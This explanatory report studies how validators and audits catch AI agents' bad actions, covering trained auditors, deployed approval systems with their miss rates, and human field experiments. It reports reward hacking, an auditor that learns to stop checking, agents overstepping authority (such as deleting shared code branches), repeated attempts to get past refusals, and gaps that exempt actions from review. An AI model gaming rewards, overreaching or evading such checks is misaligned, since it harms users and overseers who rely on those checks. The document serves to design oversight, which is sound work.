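All these reward models learned from the same mixture of answers written by all three families, so the experiment isolates the effect of shared early training. A proposer and a validator could share more weaknesses if they also share later training or are the same model under different instructions.

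### A solver and an auditor trained together

In the experiments so far, the researchers set the audit rate and used a fixed checker. The checker can also be trained. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), an auditor first learns to recognise answers that exploit a reward model, and the main training then reduces the reward for any answer the auditor flags. Agarwal and colleagues trained the auditor together with the AI it audited, so the auditor could also learn to stop checking.

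#### The equilibrium

Their solver gains an extra benefit Ω from misbehaving and receives r_A normally but r_M when an audit catches it. The auditor earns r_catch for catching misbehaviour, loses r_fp for a false alarm and pays r_audit for each audit. As in the inspection game, each side acts at a rate that leaves the other indifferent:

share of honest answers = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)

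audit probability = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

Suppose the auditor gains 1 for a catch, loses 0.5 for a false alarm and loses 0.1 for each audit. The solver is then honest 60 percent of the time. If Ω is 0.3 and the solver loses 2 when caught, the auditor checks 15 percent of answers. As on the trading desk, a harsher penalty for the solver would only reduce auditing, but raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 1 to 5 makes the solver honest 89 percent of the time.

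The developer would prefer an honest solver and almost no auditing, but fixed rewards cannot sustain that outcome, because the solver can again gain by misbehaving as soon as auditing stops. Training may not settle at the mixed equilibrium either, because each model keeps adjusting to the other's latest behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues therefore proposed changing the rewards during training to keep both models near the developer's preferred outcome.

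#### The coding experiment

The solver and the auditor started from the same 7-billion-parameter coding model. The solver either wrote a program or declined the task. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test that it predicted the program would fail or raised no objection. A separate set of reliable tests then determined whether the program was correct.

In each of 80 training rounds, a program called the controller chose one of eight reward profiles, and the solver and then the auditor trained under it. The controller kept a running average of each profile's results, scored on a fixed scale: 1 for a correct answer that passed without objection, 0.5 for a caught error, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed error. To choose a profile, it added a random amount to each average, larger for profiles it had used less recently, and picked the one with the highest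 total.

Agarwal and colleagues compared this with three baselines. The first trained the solver alone. The second trained both models but never gave a reward below zero, so the solver got zero for a wrong answer whether or not the auditor caught it. The third used the default profile throughout. They call wrong programs hallucinations and count them as a share of all tasks, including those the solver declined.

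| Training method | Wrong programs on held-out tasks |
|---|---:|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, no penalties | 60.8% |
| Both models, default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The last figure is 52 percent lower than the best baseline. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the share of tasks with wrong programs was 56.8 percent, which is 32 percent lower than the 84 percent for the version without penalties.

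#### What the solver learned

Much of the improvement came from declining tasks. On LiveCodeBench, the solver with changing rewards solved fewer problems overall than the version without penalties. On the fixed scale, it scored lower than that version, the solver trained alone, and the original model. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to attempt the tasks it had declined, it failed 99 percent of them. When they forced it to attempt every task, it failed 85 percent, about the same as the original model, so training had mainly taught it when to decline these problems.

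A proposer that declines when it recognises it has no sound proposal saves the validator checks and avoids errors. But the reward for declining has to be set correctly. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone and gave it a reward of 0.1 for declining, it declined 97.5 percent of the held-out tasks and all 400 LiveCodeBench problems, so it wrote almost no wrong programs but was useless as a solver.

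#### Why the auditor stopped checking

With the default rewards, the auditor almost stopped objecting, and partway through training it raised no objection 99.7 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to auditing becoming less worthwhile as correct programs became common. This cannot be the whole explanation, because about 60 percent of the solver's programs on held-out tasks were still wrong. Staying silent was also safer, because the auditor could lose 1 point for a false alarm and 2 for an unusable test, but nothing for failing to object to a wrong program.

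Because the auditor stayed silent, the solver no longer had a reason to decline. Under the default rewards, an undetected error earned the solver 0.1, the same as declining, and a correct program earned 1. A solver with a 10 percent chance of being right would earn 0.19 on average by guessing. Declining would earn more than guessing only if the auditor caught more than about 9 percent of the solver's errors.

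#### Whether the controller made the difference

The results show that the changing rewards worked better than the default ones, but they don't show that the controller found the best profiles. Over the 80 rounds, it used each of the eight profiles between 8 and 11 times, which is close to an even rotation. Its final estimates of their value were also nearly identical.

The mixture may have worked simply because it was stricter. Averaged over the run, the solver received about 0.17 for declining and about 0.02 for an undetected error, whereas the default profile gave 0.1 for both. A fixed profile with these average values or a random rotation might have done just as well, but neither was among the three baselines. Agarwal and colleagues also ran each method only once, so chance could have affected the size of the gap.

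The experiment did not test sparse auditing, because the reliable tests had to check every attempt. Rewards depended on whether each program was correct, and the auditor changed only the reward for a wrong program.

#### Adding random review

Agarwal and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a procedure for tasks where checking everything takes too many resources. An auditor model reads every answer, and a more reliable judge examines all the answers the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The random selection happens after the first model has answered and the auditor has made its decision, and neither model can see it. If the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, both models can lose reward.

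Reviewing a random share of unflagged answers limits the damage from an auditor that flags nothing, but the share may be too small to deter the solver. With the earlier values, the solver gains 0.3 from misbehaving and loses 2 when caught. If the judge rejects 90 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones, and the auditor flags half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, reviewing 10 percent of the rest is more than enough to deter the solver. With the same judge and an auditor that flags nothing, the random share has to be about 18 percent.

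### From training answers to approving actions

In the two main studies, training needed both a penalty and regular audits. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, audits without a penalty helped only a little, and severe penalties with few audits helped even less. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the auditor kept auditing without penalties but stopped auditing with the default penalties, and the solver made about as many errors either way. Developers should therefore set a minimum audit rate that a trained auditor cannot lower.

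In both studies, the effect also held on tasks outside the training set, where no audit could change the reward. This is encouraging for a company that can penalise an agent only before it goes into use. But the LiveCodeBench results show that a balance between answering and declining that suits the training tasks may not suit others.

The largest model in either study had 7 billion parameters. A more capable model might learn to recognise which answers an audit is likely to cover, or find falsehoods that the better check also misses. Training would then reward the falsehoods that pass the audit.

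The models in both studies also produced only text or code for a grader and had no tools to change the evidence. An agent that can alter the desk's records would keep its reward whenever it successfully hid a false claim, so training would reinforce the concealment.

Neither study involved irreversible actions. Training can tolerate thousands of undetected errors as long as rewards favor correct behavior on average. But a single bad trade could ruin a trading desk if it were large enough, so even a trading agent trained with frequent audits would need a validator that checks all of its largest trades.

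## Validators built for working agents: what they check and how they err

Even well-trained agents will propose some bad actions, so companies have begun to build validators that hold an action until a separate check passes. Most of these validators select actions by fixed rules rather than at random. The rules let some kinds of action through unchecked and require a check for all others, so the audit probability is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. Several developers have published error rates, which give a first idea of how accurate the checks are in practice.

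### Fixed rules, a classifier and a second model

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a validator for an agent that can change files, run commands and send messages on a personal computer. The agent's language model runs in a process that can only send proposals to a second process, which runs up to four checks on each one.

1. Fixed rules allow a proposal, refuse it or pass it on, depending on the kind of action and its target. For example, they always refuse access to certain files that hold credentials.
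2. A list of 37 dangerous patterns and a small classifier examine the proposal in parallel, and either can block it. If the classifier suspects an attack but is less than 85 percent confident, the proposal moves on.
3. A separate language model judges the action. It sees the action and its content but none of the conversation. By default, it can make at most 100 judgments a day.
4. The user decides. If no answer comes within five minutes, the system refuses.

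An error at any stage, such as a crash of the classifier, also blocks the action.

To test the design, Fokou assumed that an attacker had taken over the agent completely, and sent 280 harmful proposals and 50 legitimate ones straight to the validator. In the default setting, the classifier skips seven kinds of action, including writing files and sending email, and leaves them to the language model. With this setting, the validator blocked 277 of the attacks and none of the legitimate actions. When the classifier checked every action, the validator blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. The classifier had learned from examples of malicious text, not from agents' actions, and it mistook ordinary emails and files for attacks.

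The default results are probably too favourable. Fokou's first set of rules had gaps, which Fokou closed with new rules and patterns before measuring the final rates, apparently on the same attacks. The test included only 50 legitimate actions, so the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 6 percent. All three missed attacks were ambiguous actions that the language model approved, which Fokou attributes to the model's lack of context.

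Fokou also writes that the system stays safe with only the first two checks. But the language model and the user stopped 74 of the 280 attacks, so once the model has used up its 100 judgments, the system must either refuse actions like these or accept more risk.

The fixed rules took less than a millisecond. The classifier took a median of 1.9 seconds, mostly because of how the software loads it, and the language model took 2.1 seconds. As a last safeguard, the system copies a file before changing or deleting it so that the user can undo the action, but it has no way to undo a sent email.

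### Validators that read the agent's reasons

Parallax keeps the agent's reasons from the validator, but Haryanto makes them part of the check in *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, a position paper for a workshop at the 2026 AAAI conference. A responsible person first writes a mandate with a goal, hard limits, guidance for borderline cases, an expiry date and the name of someone who decides exceptions. The agent then proposes an action with a structured justification listing the relevant facts, where to find them and the limits the agent claims to meet.

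Suppose a mandate lets an agent recommend hiring as long as the firm has enough cash for six months. The firm has $1.3 million and spends $200,000 a month.

1. A program tests the hard limits against current records. A hire that adds $20,000 a month would leave 5.9 months of cash, so it fails. One that adds $10,000 would leave 6.2 months, so it passes.
2. A second language model compares the justification with the guidance. If the agent relied on an optimistic sales forecast and the guidance forbids this, the model can refuse the hire or refer it to the named person. It can never approve what the first stage refused.
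3. If the facts change, the approval lapses. Should the firm's cash fall to $1.2 million before the hire goes ahead, only 5.7 months would remain and the agent would have to start again.

Haryanto's design is close to Bańka and Chudziak's typed claims, except that the program checks every proposal and the free text also counts. Haryanto has not built or tested it.

Lindy, which sells an AI assistant for email and calendars, uses a validator of this kind. Aziz gives the company's own account in *AI Agent Guardrails*. During internal testing, the assistant sent a dozen calendar invitations that the chief executive had not asked for. Telling it to be less proactive helped only some of the time, and asking the user to confirm every action made the product tiresome.

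Lindy's software now adds a field to any action that reaches a third party, where the agent must explain why it has authority to act and quote the user's words as evidence. The validator, a second call to a language model, compares this justification with the conversation. Its instructions state that the justification is a claim and not evidence, and that only the user can authorise an action, so a client's emailed request for a report doesn't authorise the agent to send it. The validator returns a decision with its reasons and may suggest an alternative. In one case, the agent tried to delete something the user wanted to archive, so the validator blocked the deletion and suggested archiving. Text messages and direct replies to the user skip the check.

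Aziz reports that the unwanted actions stopped after the launch but gives no counts from before or after. Lindy tests the validator on 60 cases, 33 that it should block and 27 that it should allow, but has not published the scores. Even if the validator blocked all 33, its true miss rate could be almost 9 percent. Lindy's head of engineering doubted at first that asking a similar model about the same conversation would catch anything new. The company responds that a model assesses a case differently when its only task is to decide whether the user authorised the action. That is plausible, but Aziz doesn't report how many errors the two models share.

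The first version of the validator reread the whole conversation for every check, which made long tasks expensive. The second version gives the validator the same prompt as the agent, which lets the model provider reuse earlier computation. Aziz gives no figures for cost or delay.

### Automatic approval in coding agents

The best measurements come from coding agents, which write software and run commands for a user. These agents traditionally asked the user to approve each risky step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a validator that replaces most of these requests in the company's coding agent. The agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without a check. A language model checks nearly everything else in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about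 it before deciding.

The validator sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the validator into a bad decision. In tests, adding the explanations and the results of earlier actions made the validator worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's wishes. When it saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest of these but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. These results support Bańka and Chudziak's advice to ignore free text. They don't show whether Lindy's format works, because Anthropic did not test justifications that had to quote the user.

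| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all false alarms but more than doubles the misses. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

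The bad approval rate can be low even when a validator misses this large a share of unauthorised actions. Suppose 20 of 10,000 actions are unauthorised. At Anthropic's rates, the validator would stop about 17 of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless actions. Only 0.03 percent of its approvals would be bad, even though it would miss about one unauthorised action in six.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the validator recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. A user might have asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change without agreeing that it could overwrite the shared history. Anthropic's log of earlier incidents includes similar cases of overreach, such as one in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted shared branches of code.

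After a refusal, the agent may try another approach, but the system brings in the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Like a rule on resubmitting rejected trades, this limits repeated attempts to get past the check. If the validator had an independent 17 percent chance of missing each bad action, at least one of three attempts would get through 43 percent of the time.

#### Comparison with human approval

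The main alternative to a validator is a person who reviews each permission request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97 percent of these requests. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, and the validator stopped 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users.

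Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automatic approval. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The outside firm Apollo Research also attacked the validator with synthetic cases. The validator's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic gave it more information about the user's systems. In another outside test, all 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions failed with the validator on. Only about one in a thousand succeeded with it off, so the newer models were already resisting nearly all of these attacks without it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems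 themselves.

#### OpenAI's figures

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar validator for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do only limited harm. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and received no review. The validator reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

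The validator missed 9.7 percent of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It approved 99.1 percent of real requests that users had also approved, and users may have been wrong to approve some of the remaining 0.9 percent. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead the validator, and that it can't be relied on to stop a model that strategically hides its intentions.

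The two companies used different test cases, so their miss rates don't show which validator is better. Neither validator is close to perfect, as the check in Bańka and Chudziak's simulation is. If a trading desk audits 30 percent of proposals and its checks miss 17 percent of false justifications, the penalty must be at least 3.0 times the gain from a bad trade, up from 2.3 times with perfect checks.

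These rates also leave out the actions that skip review. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, from the technology outlet Machine Heart, describes a stress test in which auto mode missed 81 percent of risky actions across 128 ambiguous scenarios. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. The researchers chose difficult scenarios, so the figure doesn't predict ordinary performance, but it shows how much the miss rate depends on which actions are exempt from review.

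### Deciding on uncertain checks

Many checks produce a probability instead of a pass or fail. If a validator turns each probability into a yes or no, it may approve an action that carries several moderate risks. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, keep the probabilities and calculate the highest possible chance that an action breaks a rule, allowing for any relationship between the errors of different checks.

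In one of their examples, an agent wants to send an outside service a text based on two messages. A classifier puts the chance that the first contains confidential information at 45 percent and the second at 25 percent. The firm blocks anything with a risk of 50 percent or more. Judged separately, both messages pass. The chance that at least one is confidential depends on how the two are related:

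- 45 percent if the second is confidential only when the first is
- 59 percent if they are independent
- 70 percent if they are never both confidential.

The validator has no information about which of these is true, so it uses 70 percent and blocks the action. In general, the probability that at least one of two statements is true is at most the sum of their probabilities, and the probability that both are true is at most the smaller of those probabilities.

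A second example uses both rules. An agent removes confidential details from one file, merges it with another and sends the result to a supplier. The first file has a 90 percent chance of being confidential, the removal fails 10 percent of the time, and the second file has a 20 percent chance of being confidential. The first file leaks only if it is confidential and the removal fails, so its risk is at most 10 percent. The second file raises that limit to 30 percent. If the events are assumed to be independent, the risk is 27.2 percent, and a firm that blocks at 30 percent would allow the merged file to be sent.

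For longer tasks, an exact calculation has to consider every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that tracks the facts in pairs. It can overstate the worst-case risk but never understates it. It averaged 221 milliseconds on one set of agent tasks and 303 milliseconds on another, compared with 1.0 and 7.2 seconds for an earlier method.

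With a threshold of 20 percent, the approximation caught every command-line task whose worst-case risk was too high, while a method that assumed independence caught 60 percent. The researchers generated the probabilities at random and used the worst-case risk as the correct answer, so the test shows that the calculation is accurate but not how many real leaks it would prevent. The method also needs reliable probabilities that an attacker can't influence.

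The limit can become useless on long tasks. If each of 20 steps has a 5 percent chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 64 percent if the steps are independent, but 100 percent in the worst case. A validator that always used the worst case would then block everything, unless it had information about how the errors are related.

### A valid proof from a false record

A check that works correctly can still approve a bad action if the facts it relies on are wrong. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, calls one form of this problem the source-integrity gap. The paper uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets an agent prove a number is within a limit without revealing the number. The agent first seals the number in a form it cannot change later, then proves that the sealed number meets the limit. This takes 6.2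 milliseconds, and checking the proof takes 1.0, so a desk could easily do it for every order.

The proof does not show where the number came from. If a trade would take the desk to 115 but the agent seals the number 96, it can still give a valid proof that 96 is below 100.

Gopalakrishna prefers to run the proving program next to the system that holds the record and have that system sign the sealed number, so that the agent never handles the number. Alternatively, the system can give the agent a signed value, or secure hardware can certify which program read the number, though Gopalakrishna tested the hardware option only with a mock certification authority. None of these methods helps if someone entered the wrong figure in the record.

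Typed claims have the same weakness. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard format in which each claim carries a link to its source and a digital fingerprint of the source's contents, so an auditor can repeat the check later and detect whether the source has changed. Kadaboina acknowledges that an agent could still fabricate a source it controls. The validator should therefore choose the record itself. It could also use slower random audits to test the record, for example by comparing the desk's list of holdings with its broker's statements.

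### Approving one action in one state

An approval can also become wrong after a correct check. Suppose the desk has used 90 of its limit of 100, and the risk manager approves an order that would take it to 96. If another trade takes the desk to 98 before the order is carried out, the order would take it to 104. Two orders that each add 6 can also both pass when checked against 90, but together they take the desk to 102.

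UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on controlling agents, recommends tying each approval to one exact action and one exact state. The approval contains a fingerprint of the action, the approver's identity, an expiry time (15 minutes in the example) and a single-use number. Just before the action, the program rechecks the facts the approver relied on and stops if any have changed. If orders were simultaneous, the desk would also have to process them one at a time or set aside room under the limit as it approves each one.

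The same principle applies when a person overrules a validator. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user who overrides a refusal in Codex authorises only that exact action, for one retry, which the validator also reviews. A broader override would risk the mistake Anthropic found, in which the validator treated approval of one action as consent to a similar one.

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a way to confirm afterwards that the agent did only what the validator approved. It links every action to a signed decision and the permissions that decision granted. The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a simple task. The method can't detect an action that never enters the record, so Rhodes and Kang give the passwords and keys needed to act only to the program that carries out approved actions.

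### Which actions to sample and which to check every time

The inspection game helps explain why working validators rarely sample. As in that game, a check is worthwhile if the average gain from catching bad actions exceeds its cost. If checking doesn't change the share of bad actions, the validator does best by checking either every action of a given kind or none, unless it lacks the capacity to check them all.

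Suppose one action in 500 is bad, a check costs 5 cents and stops 83 percent of bad actions, and false alarms cost nothing. Checking is then worthwhile if a bad action does more than about $30 of harm. A faulty software release to customers would easily exceed this, but an edit that the user can undo in seconds probably wouldn't.

Random audits of the remaining actions can also deter misreports, if the agent responds to penalties, and show whether the exemptions are safe. A 1 percent sample of the 9,280 unreviewed actions in OpenAI's example would contain about 93. If none were bad, the true rate would probably be below about 3 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 clean audits, which is practical only for frequent actions. The actions should also be reversible, so that the validator can audit them afterwards without causing delay and undo any mistakes it finds.

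UT Austin sorts actions by their consequences and by how easy they are to reverse. The table's last column adds the role random audits could play.

| Kind of action | Example | UT Austin's default control | Role of random audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Reading code or logs | Automatic | Check a small sample |
| Reversible and local | Editing a separate copy | Automatic, with clean-up | Check a small sample |
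| Reversible and shared | Drafting a change for colleagues | Notify people | Check a larger sample |
| External with consequences | Sending email, releasing software | A person approves the exact action | Test the approver, in addition to checking every action |
| Irreversible | Deleting data | Two people approve, or an emergency procedure applies | Test the approvers, in addition to checking every action |

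Some users of automatic approval already make a similar distinction. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes one engineer who still checks each step by hand when working on live infrastructure, and two others who keep control of communication with colleagues.

Actions that are harmless alone can do harm in combination. Reading a file of passwords changes nothing, but sending its contents to a stranger could be disastrous. Parallax therefore labels sensitive data when the agent reads it and carries the label to later actions. With such labels, a validator can check a random sample of reads and every attempt to send labeled data out.

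On a trading desk, small hedges in a busy market are well suited to sampling because they are frequent and usually cheap to reverse. The risk manager should check every trade that is large, hard to reverse or close to a limit. It should also apply the size threshold to each trader's running total, since many small trades can add up to a large position.

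## Field experiments on audits and prior approval in human organisations

The error rates that companies publish for their validators measure how often checks go wrong, but not how the chance of a check changes what an agent proposes. Researchers have tested this effect on language models mostly by describing an audit in a prompt or by penalising small models in training. Economists have gone further by working with governments to vary audits and approval rules at random among taxpayers, village officials, factories and purchasing officers who had real money at stake. Because the rules were assigned at random, later differences between the groups are probably due to the rules.

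| Place | Who makes the claims | What the experiment changed | Nearest part of the trading desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Taxpayers | Audits and warnings of audits | The records behind the claims |
| Java, Indonesia | Village road-building teams | The chance of a government audit | The audit probability |
| Gujarat, India | Factories, through auditors they hire | Who chooses, pays and rechecks the auditors | The validator's independence |
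| Punjab, Pakistan | Purchasing officers | The power to buy without prior approval | The gating rule |

Only the experiment in Punjab concerned approval before the act. In the other three, an audit could lead to a penalty or a correction but couldn't stop the action in advance.

### Records that the taxpayer does not control

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

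The Danish tax authority learns about most income from third parties, such as employers and banks. For the rest, including much of what self-employed people earn, it relies on what taxpayers report. The audits found almost no evasion on third-party-reported income but a good deal on self-reported income. Earlier audits and threatening letters changed how much self-reported income people declared, but not how much third-party-reported income they declared.

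The break-even condition explains this pattern. Suppose a taxpayer can save 1,000 in tax by leaving out some income, but must pay the 1,000 plus a fine of 1,000 if caught. Leaving it out is profitable if the chance of detection is below 50 percent. An authority that compares every return with employers' reports will notice missing wages almost every time. To reach a 50 percent chance of detection for income that only the taxpayer knows about, it would have to audit half of all returns and find the missing income in every audit.

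Kleven and colleagues couldn't assign types of income at random, and people who report their own income may differ from wage earners in other ways. The letters are stronger evidence because they went to people chosen at random. They affected reported income only where the authority had no outside figure to check it against.

An outside record guards against false reporting only for the income it covers. If an employer pays in cash and reports nothing, there is no record to check the worker's own report against. An employer who gains from the same false report is not an independent source.

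On the trading desk, a broker's statements could serve the same purpose as the employer's report for claims about risk and net delta. The desk can then use most of its random audits on claims such as intent, for which it relies more on the trader's word.

### How much a certain audit deters

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) raised the audit probability for village road projects from about 4 percent to 100 percent. The study covered 608 villages on Java, each about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. An elected team in each village bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for the spending.

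After the villages had won their grants but before construction began, 283 of them learned that government auditors would certainly examine their project. The other 325 faced the usual 4 percent chance of an audit. Officials in neighbouring villages talk to each other, so Olken gave every village in a subdistrict the same treatment. The auditors also visited one village in each treated subdistrict early on, mainly to show that the threat was real.

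Engineers dug ten holes at random points in each road and measured the sand, rock and gravel to estimate what the road had actually cost. They combined these amounts with local prices and with wages reported by workers. Olken also had four short test roads built to measure how much material is lost in ordinary handling. The table shows roughly how far the villages' reported figures exceeded the engineers' estimates.

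| Measure | Usual 4% chance of audit | Certain audit | Estimated change, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spending on the road | 27.7% | 19.2% | −8.5 |
| Spending on the road and smaller works | 29.1% | 19.9% | −9.1 |
| Prices only | −1.8% | −1.6% | +0.2 |
| Quantities only | 27.6% | 20.7% | −6.9 |

Making an audit certain reduced missing spending on the road by about 30 percent. This estimate is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 0 to 17 percentage points, and one of Olken's alternative calculations gives a reduction of only 4.8 points. The estimate for the road and smaller works together is more stable, at about 9 points in every version.

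Most of this effect came from deterrence. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and the effect was about the same whether or not a village had received an early visit.

#### Why a fifth was still missing

Almost 20 percent of spending was still missing in the audited villages, although stealing should stop when an audit is certain and the penalty exceeds the gain. The auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages, but these were usually procedural. Half the villages had not kept the daily ledger properly, 38 percent had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and 17 percent lacked receipts. Such findings may look suspicious but rarely prove theft, so the chance of a serious penalty was much lower than the audit probability of 1.

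Prosecutions of village officials were rare, so the main threat was that the auditors would read their findings at an open village meeting. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimates that guaranteeing an audit cut missing spending to about 6 percent. This is consistent with Becker's view that the penalty matters as well as the chance of detection. The evidence is weaker than the main result because Olken didn't assign the election dates, and villages with upcoming elections may have differed in other ways.

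A failed audit has a more definite consequence under the exchange–audit protocol, because the gating rule rejects the trade. But the audit findings must also clearly distinguish a false claim from a badly completed form. If the risk manager treated both as minor faults, even auditing every proposal could do little to deter the trader from making false claims.

#### Cheating where nobody looks

The last two rows of the table show that villages reported prices almost exactly but inflated quantities, probably because an auditor can look up the price of sand more easily than measure how much of it lies under a road.

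The audits also seem to have pushed some officials towards favouritism in hiring, which the auditors didn't examine. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in the others, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. About 30 percent of all households surveyed had such work. The officials may instead have wanted workers they could trust. Olken leans towards favouritism as the explanation, partly because officials' relatives were more likely to hold the better-paid jobs, but calls the evidence suggestive.

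#### Audits and other watchers

Olken also tried to get ordinary villagers to watch the spending. In some villages, hundreds of invitations went out to the meetings where the team accounted for the money. In others, villagers received anonymous comment forms as well. Attendance rose, but on average neither measure reduced missing spending by a statistically significant amount.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) offer an explanation in a later draft with the same main title, *Monitoring Corruption*. They returned to the experiment and found that villagers' participation substantially reduced missing spending where there was no audit, but that this effect disappeared where there was one. They argue that people put less effort into watching officials when they expect a credible auditor to do it.

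The rollup model predicts something similar for validators that can rely on each other. If users also review an agent's actions, a company that adds random audits should therefore measure whether those users become less careful. If they do, the audits add less protection than one would expect from their detection rate alone.

#### What the audits cost

An audit cost $335 per village, or $366 including the time villagers spent at the extra meetings, and reduced theft by about $468. By this simple comparison, the audits paid for themselves, although not by a wide margin.

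Auditing fewer villages might have been better value. If a 50 percent chance of an audit had achieved three-quarters of the reduction, for example, the programme would have saved about $351 per village at a cost of about $183. Olken raises the possibility of diminishing returns but compared only a 4 percent chance of an audit with a 100 percent chance. A trading desk therefore can't use the experiment to decide whether to audit 10, 30 or 60 percent of proposals.

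### Auditors chosen and paid by the factories they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these audits had largely stopped providing information. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about $800, which suggests that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

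In their reports on airborne particles, auditors put 73 percent of readings between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. When independent engineers measured the same plants, only 19 percent of readings fell in that range, and 59 percent were over the limit.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the ordinary system. For the others, four things changed:

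- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20 percent of readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy as measured by the rechecks. It ranged from $700 for the least accurate quarter of auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

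Under the ordinary system, auditors' reports showed compliance 29 percentage points more often than the engineers' readings did. The reform reduced this gap by about 80 percent. In the terms of the trading desk, an auditor's finding of compliance is an approval, so these figures imply a bad approval rate of at least 34 percent under the ordinary system and at least about 8 percent under the reformed one. Emissions vary from day to day, so some of the remaining mismatches may have been honest.

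Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more violations at the plants covered by the reform, so the improvement can't have come only from better auditors joining the reformed system. A firm's reports differed depending on who chose the firm, who paid it and who might recheck its work.

#### Which change mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Two comparisons that weren't part of the random assignment offer partial clues. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors whose work had recently been subject to a recheck also became more accurate even at ordinary plants, perhaps because they thought a recheck might happen there too.

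The parts may also work only in combination. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor known to be lenient would attract business despite occasional rechecks. If a central fund paid auditors well but nobody rechecked their work, they could invent the readings, or take a payment from the plant as well.

#### What the factories did

More honest reports also led the factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audit visits, emissions at factories in the reformed group were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

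The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the regulator's habit of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which meant that a plant slightly over it had little to lose from an honest report.

The regulator did impose these penalties, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten. Accurate reports would probably have had less effect if the regulator had never acted on them.

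### When the approver gains nothing from a good purchase

In Punjab, Pakistan, a separate accounting office normally has to approve public purchases before the government pays for them. Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, tested what happens when purchasing officers depend less on this approval. Of the 600 officers in the experiment, some received more authority over their purchases, some a bonus for good performance, some both and some neither.

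Giving officers more authority, without bonuses, lowered the prices they paid by 9 percent with no loss of quality. The effect was stronger where the approving official tended to delay purchases until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had an effect mainly where the approver did not cause such delays, since an officer can do little to earn a bonus while waiting for approval.

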